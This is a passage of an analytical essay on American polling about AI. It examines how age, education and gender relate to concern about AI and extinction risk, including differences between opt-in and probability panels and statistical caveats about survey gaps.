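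In other polls, excluding undecided respondents can reverse an age gap. Quinnipiac University found that 55% of the youngest generation it polled and 48% of the oldest, people born before 1946, thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. But 30% of the oldest had no opinion, compared with 9% of the youngest. Among those who gave an opinion, the oldest were more pessimistic, at 69% compared with 60% of the youngest. This reversal may be chance, because national samples include few very old people. Still, a low figure for people in their eighties may reflect how many have no opinion rather than how relaxed they are about AI.

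### Young respondents in opt-in panels

The best way to test whether the type of panel matters is to compare surveys that asked nearly the same question at nearly the same time. Two polls on local data centres did so. At the end of May, in a poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) asked members of its opt-in panel about building data centres in their communities. A few weeks later, Annenberg asked members of its probability panel about new data centres in their area.

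| Answer | Survey | Type of panel | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose local data centres | Annenberg | Probability | 70% (under 30) | 57% (65 and over) |
| Oppose local data centres | YouGov | Opt-in | 50% (under 30) | 62% (30 and over) |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew | Probability | 55% (under 30) | 59% (65 and over) |
| Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI | AI Policy Institute | Opt-in | 41% (18 to 34) | 73% (65 and over) |

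Overall opposition was almost the same in the two surveys, at 61% and 60%, but the age gaps ran in opposite directions. In Annenberg's survey, opposition was about 59% among respondents aged 30 and over and 11 points higher among under-30s. In YouGov's poll, it was 12 points lower among under-30s than among older respondents. Even if YouGov interviewed only 200 people under 30, the margin of error on the 23-point difference between these gaps would be about 13 points. The wording differed slightly, since YouGov first explained what a data centre is and Annenberg offered a neutral answer, but neither difference seems likely to explain why the young were the most opposed group in one survey and the least opposed in the other.

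Other questions fit the same pattern. In Pew's survey, under-30s were the most likely age group to expect AI to be bad for them personally. In YouGov's poll, adults under 45 were more likely to expect a positive effect on their lives than a negative one (45% against 32%), while older adults were more likely to expect a negative effect (38% against 31%). An earlier YouGov poll, in May (2026), found that 64% of under-30s and 79% of over-65s thought AI was developing too fast. In the autumn, AP-NORC, which uses a probability panel, also asked about the pace of development, and people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News (2026), which used YouGov, and Pew disagree in the same way about future job numbers.

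Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes a problem with young respondents in opt-in panels. People who join for money or other rewards sometimes click through a questionnaire without reading it, and some of them give a false age. In a February 2022 experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true figure rounds to zero. In December 2023, an opt-in poll made headlines because 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew repeated the question word for word on its probability panel the following month, and 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. Opposition to legal abortion among young adults was 48% in the opt-in poll and 23% in Pew's. Hispanic respondents showed the same problem, and Pew's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates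 among demographic subgroups* (2023) also found especially large errors for young and Hispanic adults in opt-in samples.

The AI Policy Institute's poll shows some signs of careless answers. Asked about a bill requiring companies to test powerful AI systems for safety, 46% of voters aged 18 to 34 were in favour, 32% were against and 22% were not sure, which is not very far from an even three-way split. Among the over-65s, 83% were in favour and 4% were against. The institute adjusted its weights according to whether respondents passed attention checks, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. Alternatively, young voters may be more divided about regulation. Annenberg's survey makes that less likely, since 74% of its under-30s and 70% of its over-65s thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, though people who think so may still not support a particular bill.

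Random clicking could not have produced the whole age gap in the institute's poll. Among the youngest voters, 77% agreed with the statement about the risk of losing control of AI. People who choose at random between "agree", "disagree" and "not sure" will agree a third of the time. Even if everyone else agreed, therefore, no more than about a third of the group could have been clicking at random. On the question about excitement and concern, which had six possible answers, a sixth of the random clickers would have chosen "mostly concerned". If *c* is the share of the serious respondents who were mostly concerned, then

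0.27 = ⅓ × ⅙ + ⅔ × *c*

which gives *c* = 0.32. That is still 17 points below the share among the over-65s. The calculation does not cover careless people who agree with everything, and Pew found that implausible "yes" answers were common among young opt-in respondents.

Careless answers from young respondents also cannot explain how older people answered. Compared with Pew's figures, the institute's youngest group was 14 points less concerned and its oldest group was 14 points more concerned, so half of the disagreement between the two surveys comes from the oldest group. The answer scale may explain some of that half. Young people in opt-in panels also seem to worry about some risks. In YouGov's May poll, 60% of under-30s were worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, a larger share than among older adults.

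Panel type is still the most likely reason for much of the disagreement, and probability panels deserve more weight on questions of age. Nobody has tested this directly for AI by asking both kinds of panel the same questions in the same week, as Pew more or less did with questions about the Holocaust. Until someone does, readers who see a poll in which young people are unusually keen on AI should first check how the pollster recruited its respondents.

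### How the gap changed between 2021 and 2026

Some of the disagreement between surveys comes from comparing different years. Pew has asked every year since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI, and McClain and Park give the results by age. The last column in the table is the share of under-30s who were more concerned minus the share of over-65s who were, so a negative number means the old were more concerned.

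| More concerned than excited | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | −12 |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | −16 |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | −19 |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | −20 |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | −9 |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | −4 |

Until 2024, Americans' concern about AI rose steadily with age in every survey. The gap between the young and the over-65s then shrank from 20 points to 4 in two years, because concern among the young rose by 16 points while the share of over-65s who were concerned stayed at 59%.

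Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, and they are now the least concerned of the four age groups. The largest difference in the latest survey is between them and the next group up in age. Comparing adults under 50 with adults over 50 would hide this pattern and show almost no age gap in 2026.

Excitement has moved less.

| More excited than concerned | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap |
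|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25% | 21% | 13% | 11% | 14 |
| 2022 | 19% | 18% | 14% | 10% | 9 |
| 2023 | 17% | 13% | 7% | 4% | 13 |
| 2024 | 19% | 14% | 7% | 4% | 15 |
| 2025 | 14% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 10 |
| 2026 | 11% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 7 |

In 2026, young adults were nearly as likely as the over-65s to be mainly concerned and still somewhat more likely to be mainly excited, because fewer of them had mixed feelings. Few people of any age are now mainly excited.

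A second series shows the same change among the young. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey in which Gallup and Bentley University asked respondents whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Among adults under 30, the share choosing more harm was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults it was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, so young adults went from 10 points below the national figure to 8 points above it. The share of young adults who don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29% to 41% in the last year.

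Two organisations that asked different questions found similar movements, so sampling error is a poor explanation for the rise. The rise is also a reason not to rely on older articles about age and AI, because a 2023 finding that the young are more relaxed may have been sound at the time but would be wrong today.

### Extinction

In two 2023 surveys, younger people were more concerned than older people about AI causing human extinction, but less concerned about AI in general. In April, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 60% of under-30s were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey the same year, the over-65s were 19 points more likely than the under-30s to be more concerned than excited about AI.

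YouGov asked about AI alongside other threats partly because an earlier poll that month, of 20,810 adults, had drawn criticism for leading respondents towards a worried answer. The earlier poll had also found an age gap. The new poll first asked how likely people thought each cause of extinction was, then asked how concerned they were about the causes they had not called impossible. About one in ten thought extinction by AI was impossible.

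| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | Were the young more concerned? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | No difference |
| World war | 66% | No difference |
| Pandemic | 53% | Not stated |
| Climate change | 52% | Yes |
| AI | 46% | Yes |
| Act of God | 42% | Yes |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | Yes |
| Worldwide inability to have children | 31% | Yes |
| Alien invasion | 25% | Yes |

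Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 62% of under-30s and 29% of over-65s were concerned about the end of the human race. The age gaps for climate change, asteroids, acts of God, infertility and aliens were all about as large as the one for AI. Young people's concern about extinction in 2023 therefore covered several threats and was not mainly about AI. People who often used AI tools were also more concerned, and they may have been younger on average.

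Part of the gap in concern came from beliefs about how likely extinction was. Among under-30s, 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade, compared with 13% of over-65s. But this 17-point gap is about half the 33-point gap in concern, and it narrowed when YouGov asked about longer periods. The young seem to have thought extinction somewhat more likely and also to have been more willing to call themselves concerned about it. Rethink Priorities also found in 2023 that older people thought extinction from AI less likely.

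YouGov's panel is opt-in, so careless respondents may have inflated the figures for the young, and the large age gap on alien invasion is a possible sign of this. But careless answers can't be the whole explanation. If some under-30s said they were concerned about everything and the rest felt as the over-65s did, the first group would have to be 43% of under-30s to raise concern about AI from 30% to 60%. That would also have raised young adults' concern about nuclear weapons about 15 points above that of the old, and YouGov found no difference there.

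It is unclear whether the pattern held in 2026, because the headline results of this year's extinction polls, including those from Quinnipiac University and Jain, combine all ages and both men and women. Two YouGov results also combine all ages. In its March survey, 41% were concerned that some technology will end the human race. In its poll at the end of May, 22% of Americans agreed, and 50% disagreed, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence.

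The closest evidence by age comes from the AI Policy Institute, and it shows the opposite pattern. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 77% agreed with the statement about losing control of AI, compared with 89% of those aged 65 and over. For the statement about a guaranteed off switch, the shares were 74% and 94%. Young voters were more often unsure, but they were also more likely to disagree with the off-switch statement (13% against 2%). The statements are about control and regulation rather than extinction, and the young respondents in this poll may be unreliable, so the poll isn't good evidence that the extinction gap has reversed. Still, it is risky to assume that the 2023 gap exists today. YouGov (2025) also found that concern about extinction by AI had risen since March of that year, so attitudes can change within months.

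### Age, generation and period

A difference between young and old people in a survey can have two explanations. One is an age effect, in which people change their minds as they grow older. Retirement, for example, ends most people's worries about losing their own job. The other is a generation effect, in which people born at different times carry different attitudes through life. Someone who grew up during the Cold War may worry about nuclear weapons for the rest of their life. There are also period effects, which change the views of people of all ages at about the same time, as a major accident or a new product might.

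A single survey cannot separate age from generation, because everyone who was under 30 in June 2026 was also born after June 1996. The two labels describe the same people. Repeating the survey helps, but it does not fully solve the problem, because the three quantities are linked:

age = survey year − birth year

Suppose a researcher describes the level of concern as

*a* × age + *b* × birth year + *c* × survey year

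and finds values of *a*, *b* and *c* that fit the data. Adding any number *k* to both *a* and *b* and subtracting it from *c* changes the result by *k* × (age + birth year − survey year), which is always zero. The new values fit exactly as well as the old ones, so no amount of data of this kind can show how much of a steady trend is due to each. Researchers have to add an assumption from outside the survey, for instance that ageing by a year or two makes little difference.

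Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. Between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, concern rose by 13 points among the under-30s, 14 among people aged 30 to 49, and 16 in each of the two older groups. People aged only a year in that time and most stayed in the same age group, so this was almost certainly a period effect. ChatGPT's release in late November 2022 is an obvious candidate for the cause, though the survey can't confirm that.

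The later rise among the young is different because the other groups did not share it. One possibility is that new, more worried people entered the group as they turned 18. About two of the twelve birth years in the 18–29 group were new in 2026, and the other ten had been in it in 2024, when 39% were concerned. If those ten had not changed their minds and every single newcomer was concerned, the share in 2026 would have been

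10/12 × 39% + 2/12 × 100% = 49%

The actual share was 55%. Unless the people who left the group were much less concerned than those who stayed, or sampling error was unusually large, many young adults must have changed their minds between 2024 and 2026. Ageing is not a plausible reason, because going from 27 to 29 would have to affect concern far more than going from 60 to 62. Also, in the 2024 survey, people aged 30 to 49 were only 8 points more concerned than the under-30s, despite being on average well over ten years older.

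Something therefore changed the views of people in their twenties in those years but had little effect on older adults, or even the opposite effect. The Pew series cannot show whether it affected them because of their stage of life or because of their generation. Many people in their twenties are looking for their first proper job. If that is why they became more concerned, they may worry less once they are settled, while the next group of people in their twenties becomes concerned in turn. If they became more concerned because they grew up with AI in their classrooms and on their phones, the concern should stay with them as they age.

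These two explanations predict different results in 2036, when people born between 1997 and 2006 will be in their thirties. To tell them apart, Pew would have to publish its results by year of birth as well as by age group, because the people in each age group change over time. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be better. Annenberg did this with 1,241 people in 2026. Over four months, the share of under-30s who expected AI to harm the country fell from 53% to 47%, a change well within the margin of error. Four months is too short to measure the effect of ageing, but a similar panel run for ten years could show whether young adults who are worried now are still worried at 35.

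## Education: why the direction changes with the question

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 30% of graduates were "mostly concerned" about AI, compared with 36% of other voters, but 57% of graduates were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 55% of other voters. A journalist could use the same question to report that educated people worry less or that they worry more. Both differences are within their margins of error, but on other questions the education gaps are too large to be due to chance, and they are not all in the same direction.

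More educated people gave more positive answers in older surveys, which asked about benefits rather than worry. In Zhang and Dafoe's early survey, 57% of people with a four-year degree supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with a high school education or less. The Center for the Governance of AI cites a 2018 Morning Consult poll in which 38% of people with postgraduate education thought automation had helped American workers, twice the share among people without a degree. When Rethink Priorities asked about worry in 2023, people with at most a high school education were slightly more likely than others not to worry about AI at all.

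### Moderate answers and moderate policies

The AI Policy Institute interviewed 320 graduates and 687 other voters. The margins in the table use the poll's design effect of 1.85.

| Answer | Graduates | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or mostly excited | 22% | 16% | 6 ± 7 |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 19% | 8 ± 8 |
| Mostly concerned | 30% | 36% | −6 ± 8 |
| Serious risk of losing control, which Congress should address | 86% | 82% | 4 ± 6 |
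| Temporary ban rather than no regulation | 63% | 63% | 0 ± 9 |
| Temporary ban rather than mandatory safety measures | 13% | 25% | −12 ± 7 |
| Support a bill requiring safety tests | 80% | 66% | 14 ± 8 |
| Support shared international safety standards | 64% | 49% | 15 ± 9 |

Each of the first three rows is weak evidence alone, but together they show that graduates answered less strongly than other voters. Among graduates, 46% said they were "somewhat" excited or "somewhat" concerned, compared with 29% of other voters, a gap of 17 ± 9 points. Graduates were less likely to choose "mostly" in either direction (33% against 42%). Comparing only the people who are "mostly" concerned therefore makes graduates look less concerned than they are.

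Part of the gap in strong concern also comes from gender. Men make up 56% of the graduates in the poll and 43% of the others, and women were 21 points more likely than men to be mostly concerned. The difference in gender mix alone would make graduates about 3 points less likely to be mostly concerned (0.13 × 21), which is half of the observed gap.

The small gap on losing control of AI comes from people without an opinion. Some 11% of non-graduates were not sure, compared with 7% of graduates. Among those with an opinion, 93% of non-graduates and 92% of graduates agreed with the statement.

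The two questions about a temporary ban on more powerful AI are more informative, because the same people answered both. When the alternative was no regulation, graduates and non-graduates were equally likely to choose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, support for the ban fell by 50 points among graduates and by 38 points among non-graduates. This 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since even a strict correction for the poll's 25 questions on AI would widen its margin of error only from 7 points to between 10 and 11. Gender can't explain the difference either, since men and women chose the ban equally often.

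Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to support safety tests and international standards, and less likely to oppose them. Among people with an opinion on international standards, 77% of graduates were in favour, compared with 62% of non-graduates. But graduates were less likely to support a ban, so treating support for a ban as a sign of fear would suggest that they fear AI less than non-graduates, while treating support for safety tests as the sign would suggest the opposite. It seems more likely that the two groups prefer different remedies.

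### Harm in named areas

Graduates also look more worried when a pollster asks about particular parts of society. In an undated account of a survey about AI's effects by 2040, Elon University reports that 59% of graduates expected more harm than good for politics and elections, compared with 40% of people with a high school education or less. Graduates were also more pessimistic about privacy, wealth inequality, universities and civility. But they were more hopeful about people's daily work tasks, where 46% expected a mainly positive effect, compared with 21% of the less educated group. Both gaps would exceed their margins of error even if Elon University had interviewed only 200 people in each group. With a design effect of 1.7, those margins would be about 13 points for elections and 12 for work.

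These gaps are not directly comparable with those in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Elon University compared graduates with people who had at most finished high school, leaving out everyone in between. The AI Policy Institute counted everyone without a bachelor's degree as a non-graduate, and 57% of them had attended some college or held a two-year degree. If that middle group's answers on elections were halfway between those of the other two groups, the 19-point gap would shrink to about 14 points under the institute's definition. The 28-point gap in Zhang and Dafoe's survey also leaves out the middle group.

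A smaller study found no such pattern. In *What’s scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports how 403 Americans rated 16 possible problems with AI for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025. They rated their concern about each problem, from misinformation and job losses to superintelligence, on a five-step scale from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Education had no notable correlation with concern about any of the problems.

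However, the study counted only correlations above 0.15 as notable, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 12-point gap on the ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, so the study's results could easily omit a real gap of that size. The study makes very large education gaps in concern unlikely, at least among people who sign up for online studies, but it does not contradict Elon University's findings.

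### Extinction

Few polls on concern about extinction publish results by education. YouGov's April 2026 poll does, and its results suggest that people without degrees are more concerned. If a third of the sample had degrees, the gap is 3 ± 8 points among all respondents and 12 ± 9 points among those who gave an opinion.

Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how the undecided would answer if pressed. If all the undecided non-graduates were concerned and none of the undecided graduates were, concern would be 25 points higher among non-graduates. In the opposite case, it would be 7 points higher among graduates. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is wide enough that the 3-point gap is weak evidence of how the groups differ.

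The published tables of other polls are less helpful. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults in October 2025 and included a question about extinction. Its tables split answers by gender, age, race, party, voter registration, income and 2024 vote, but not by education, although YouGov used education to weight the sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also weights by education, but its tables have no education column. Income is a poor substitute because about a tenth of the Yahoo/YouGov sample is in none of the three income bands, and some people with degrees, such as retired teachers, may have low incomes.

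Rethink Priorities reported in 2023 that people's estimates of the likelihood of extinction showed no pattern by education. There is thus one recent national result on how education relates to concern about extinction, but no good evidence on how it relates to how likely people think extinction is.

### What a degree may stand for

A gap between graduates and others may have little to do with what people learned at university. Graduates tend to earn more and do different kinds of work. They may also know more about AI, trust institutions more or be readier to give an opinion. The Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) found that Americans who often interacted with AI were most likely to be men, millennials, people with postgraduate education and people with incomes of at least $100,000. Because these groups overlap, a difference between heavy and light users can easily look like an education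 gap.

Some evidence suggests that graduates are readier to give an opinion. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, non-graduates were more often unsure on each of the 25 questions about AI, by about 5 points on average. This lowers both their support for and their opposition to almost any policy. It can't explain why they were more likely than graduates to oppose international standards (30% compared with 19%) or to choose the ban.

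A difference in trust in institutions would fit those results better. Graduates were more likely to want the government rather than companies to lead on safety standards (68% against 58%) and to support a permanent legal basis for the federal office that evaluates AI models (73% against 58%). People who doubt that officials can make safety measures work may prefer a simple ban, even if they are no more afraid of AI. But the poll did not ask about trust, and graduates may just have known more about the office.

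Income is easier to examine because many pollsters ask about it. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that in an April poll by Fox News, 54% of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. Suppose that 40% of voters live in such households. Then about 36% of the other voters must be favourable, 18 points fewer. If 60% of graduates and 27% of non-graduates live in the richer households, income alone would make graduates more favourable by

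(0.60 − 0.27) × 18 = 6 points

This assumes that the whole 18-point difference is due to income. Some of it could be due to education, since richer voters are more often graduates. A multiple regression can separate the two. In Zhang and Dafoe's regression, education still predicted support for AI after controlling for income and programming experience, so those two factors did not fully explain the link between education and support.

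The Clearer Thinking study also used a regression, which predicted people's average concern about the 16 problems from 12 traits, including education, household income, social class and self-rated knowledge of AI. Only being a woman and being spiritual had a notable effect. Together, the 12 traits accounted for 8% of the variation in concern, and 12 irrelevant traits would be expected to account for about 3% by chance in a sample of that size. So education probably has no large effect on average concern, either by itself or through income and knowledge. But an average can hide differences that cancel out. Someone who worries about elections but not jobs may have the same average as someone with the opposite worries.

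The more closely education is related to the other traits, the less precisely a regression can estimate its separate effect. If the other 11 traits predicted half of the variation in education, the variance of the estimated education effect would double, as if the study had about 200 participants instead of 403. A close relationship therefore makes a result of "no significant effect" weaker evidence that education has no effect.

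Education is one of the reasons people earn more, so a regression that holds income equal removes part of education's effect, and a larger sample would not fix this. The regression estimates the difference between graduates and non-graduates on the same income, but a reader of a poll may want to know whether the two groups differ overall. There may be a gap in one comparison and not the other. Trust and type of job, which neither regression is known to have included, could still explain any gap that remains.

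### Does the gender gap depend on education?

Balara describes women without a college degree as among "the biggest drivers of AI pessimism", because 60% of them had an unfavourable opinion of AI, compared with 54% of all voters. This might suggest that the gender gap is larger among people without degrees. Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one trait depends on another. Here it is the difference between two gender gaps:

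interaction = (women without degrees − men without degrees) − (graduate women − graduate men)

Computing this takes four percentages, and the article gives only one. The 60% figure is consistent with very different answers. Suppose women without degrees and men without degrees each make up 30% of voters, and graduate women and graduate men each make up 20%. The following two sets of unfavourable shares then both average 54%.

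| Group | Same gender gap at both levels | Gender gap only without degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Women without degrees | 60% | 60% |
| Men without degrees | 50% | 51% |
| Graduate women | 58% | 51% |
| Graduate men | 48% | 51% |

In the first case, the interaction between gender and education is zero. Women without degrees stand out only because women are more negative than men and non-graduates are slightly more negative than graduates. In the second, graduate women think like graduate men, and the gender gap appears only among people without degrees.

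Even with all four percentages, the poll would be too small to distinguish the two cases. Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,001 registered voters. With the group sizes assumed above and no allowance for weighting, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 13 points, more than the 9-point difference between the cases. If all four groups are equally large, the margin on the interaction is twice the margin on the overall gender gap, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the gap takes four times as many interviews. Pew's February survey of 5,119 people would have a margin of about 8 points on the interaction, at a design effect of 2.

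The question also measures more than perceived risk. Fox News asked whether voters had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of "artificial intelligence technology", alongside the political parties, Donald Trump and sanctuary cities. A voter may dislike AI for its effect on prices or the internet without thinking it dangerous.

The closest evidence on how gender and education interact comes from Britain, where King's College London found that the gender gap was no smaller among university students than among the general public. This doesn't support the idea that higher education narrows the gap between men's and women's views of AI. But students are also younger than most graduates, so comparing graduates and non-graduates of the same age would be a better test.

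## Explanation one: general sensitivity to risk

Women may be more worried about AI because they are more sensitive to risks of every kind. If so, they should also be more worried than men about hazards unrelated to AI, and by a similar amount. The gap on AI should shrink when researchers compare men and women with the same attitude to risk.

Sensitivity to risk can mean risk aversion, which is a preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same or a higher average payoff. It can also mean a tendency to see hazards as dangerous. A person can have one trait without the other. For example, a keen gambler may think nuclear waste is deadly. The main study on AI measured risk aversion, while older studies of pollution, smoking and nuclear power mostly measured how dangerous people thought each hazard was.

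### A sure $1,000 or a gamble

The most direct test of this explanation for AI is *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and three other social scientists. According to Caltech, where one of them works, the data came from an opt-in YouGov panel in November 2023. The 3,049 respondents, who lived in the United States and Canada, rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the potential risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Both averages are just below the midpoint of 5, so even women, on average, did not quite agree with the statement.

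Women's average score was 11% higher than men's (4.87 ÷ 4.38 = 1.11). Euronews (2026) misreported this as women being about 11% more likely than men to say that the risks outweigh the benefits, but the averages do not show how many people of either sex agreed. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers had been numbered from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, the averages would have been 5.87 and 5.38, a difference of 9%.

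Comparing the gap with how much individuals differ is more informative. If the standard deviation of the answers was 2.75 points, which is plausible for such a scale, the gap of 0.49 points is 0.18 standard deviations. A randomly chosen woman would then give a higher score than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time. The gap is small but probably not due to chance, since its margin of error would be 0.25 points even with a design effect of 1.65.

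In Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, Magistro says the gender gap on AI is about as large as the one on trade, where researchers have long found women more protectionist than men. That fits a general sensitivity to risk. But people can lose their jobs to both trade and AI, so the similarity may come from worry about job loss.

To measure risk aversion, the researchers asked respondents whether they would prefer $1,000 for certain or a 50% chance of $2,000. The gamble also pays $1,000 on average, so a person who prefers the sure money is risk-averse. Women chose the sure money more often than men at every level of education. Men and women who chose the gamble thought AI was about equally risky, and a clear gender gap appeared only among people who chose the sure money.

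This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. If the gap existed just because more women are risk-averse, men and women who made the same choice would have the same view of AI. Suppose that 75% of women and 65% of men took the sure money, and that those who did so scored higher on AI risk than those who gambled, by 1.1 points among women and 0.5 points among men. The overall gap would then be

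0.75 × 1.1 − 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.50

which is close to the real one. But the 10-point difference in how many took the sure money would account for only 0.05 to 0.11 points of it (0.10 × 0.5 or 0.10 × 1.1). The rest would be a difference between men and women who made the same choice.

That difference may arise because a single choice measures risk aversion crudely. A person who would switch to the gamble for a prize of $2,100 gives the same answer as one who would refuse it for $10,000. If the women who took the sure money were more risk-averse than the men who did, the question would not show it, and risk aversion could explain more of the gap than it appears to. A series of gambles with rising prizes would test this. There may also have been a gap among the gamblers that was too small to detect. If 30% of respondents chose the gamble, the margin of error on the gender gap among them would be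 about 0.36 points, even before allowing for weighting.

The researchers also measured exposure to harm from AI, mainly by education, on the assumption that graduates adapt more easily to new technology. In additional analyses, they used measures based on people's jobs. People with more education thought AI less risky, but women thought it riskier than men with the same education did. *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) mentions that women are rapidly overtaking men in post-secondary education, so exposure measured this way should, if anything, make women less worried than men. Measures based on jobs are more promising, but Fortune (2026) reports that women saw more risk than men both in jobs that AI complements and in jobs that it could automate.

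Published summaries describe risk aversion and exposure as the two key drivers of the gap but don't give the share each explains. The two measures probably leave much of the gap unexplained, because men and women still differ when they have the same education or when both chose the guaranteed money.

### When job gains are certain

The study also included an experiment in which respondents read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the probability that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%. At 30%, women's support for the company's plan averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale and men's averaged 2.98. At 100%, the gap disappeared.

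Risk aversion is a simple explanation. If the gains are certain, risk-averse people have no special reason to object. Magistro concluded that the gap seems to be "about aversion to uncertainty".

However, lowering the probability of job gains makes the expected outcome worse as well as less certain. At 30%, the company will probably not add jobs. Women who mind job losses more than men do would become less supportive even if they did not dislike uncertainty. If *p* is the probability of job gains, a stronger dislike of losses would produce a gap proportional to the chance of a bad outcome, 1 − *p*. A stronger dislike of uncertainty would produce a gap proportional to the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when either outcome is certain. The table shows the gaps expected under each idea, with both set to match the observed gap of 0.35 points at 30%.

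| Probability of job gains | Gap if women mind losses more | Gap if women mind uncertainty more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

Both ideas predict that the gap will vanish when gains are certain, so its disappearance doesn't help us choose between them. The best test would be a company certain to lose jobs, but the experiment stopped at 30%.

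The experiment establishes that the probability of job gains affects support, because the researchers assigned the probabilities at random. But they could not randomly assign gender or risk aversion, so women's stronger reaction may come from any difference between men and women, including in what they expect to happen to people like themselves. It would help to know whether the people who had chosen the sure $1,000 also reacted most strongly to the falling probability.

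ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women also became more supportive of government intervention when job losses were likely to outweigh gains, while men's support barely changed. In open-ended answers, women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits of AI were, and another 2 to 3 points more likely to be unsure whether there were any benefits or to say there were none. This resembles Pew's finding that the gender gap is larger for good expectations than for bad ones.

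None of this is good evidence about extinction. The scenario was about jobs at a single company, and a guarantee of more jobs would not reassure someone who expects AI to escape human control. The Brighter Side of News reports that women mentioned loss of control more often than men in their written answers, but gives no figures. The researchers also did not ask how likely people thought extinction was, so a person who chose the sure $1,000 may still think extinction is impossible.

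### The white male effect

If women are more sensitive to risk in general, they should also judge other hazards more dangerous than men do. Many studies of environmental and health hazards have found this, but in one influential survey the difference was mostly between white men and everyone else.

In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz analysed a survey of 1,275 white and 214 non-white Americans. Respondents rated the risk to the public from 25 hazards, including smoking, pesticides in food, nuclear waste and air travel. White women gave much higher ratings than white men, but non-white men and women gave ratings similar to each other's. White men gave lower ratings than all three other groups, which Slovic and other researchers later called the "white male effect".

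About 30% of the white men accounted for much of the gap. They rated the risks extremely low, and they were better educated, richer, more conservative and more trusting of experts and institutions than other respondents. The remaining white men were not very different from the rest of the sample. This pattern is hard to explain by something that all women share, which would predict a gender gap of about the same size in every racial group. The three researchers pointed to power, status and trust instead. People who run institutions or benefit from them may find it easier to believe that those institutions control hazards.

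The non-white sample was small, though. If it had equal numbers of men and women, the margin of error on the gender gap in any one rating would be about 0.27 standard deviations, so a gap the size of the one on AI (0.18) could easily have gone unnoticed. Melissa Finucane and colleagues therefore interviewed more people from minority groups for *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), a survey of about 1,200 adults. White men again tended to give the lowest ratings, and non-white women often gave the highest, which suggests that a gender gap exists outside the white population too.

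Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). They argued that people resist claims that an activity is dangerous when their group's standing depends on it. For example, a man whose status comes from success in industry has a reason to doubt that industry is poisoning the environment. Kahan's team surveyed about 1,800 Americans and scored their values on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. Most of the white male effect on environmental risks and guns came from white men with hierarchical and individualist values, who were extremely sceptical of those dangers. But people with hierarchical values saw more health risk in abortion than egalitarians did. A general sensitivity to risk does not easily explain why the same people can be relaxed about one hazard and alarmed about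 another.

Early research on AI did not show the political pattern that Kahan found for the environment. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 study, found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in AI that makes medical diagnoses. The result for AI in general was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Men still saw less risk than women in both uses and in AI in general after the researchers controlled for conservatism and other traits. A tendency among conservative men to dismiss danger is therefore a poor explanation for the gender gap on AI at that time.

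They may be a better explanation today. Since 2023, liberals have become much more concerned than conservatives about extinction by AI, so AI may be turning into the kind of political issue that Kahan studied. If so, the gender gap should be largest among white people with conservative or individualist values. To test this, a pollster would have to publish results for men and women within each racial and political group, and the AI Policy Institute's poll is far too small for that.

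### How large is the difference in risk aversion?

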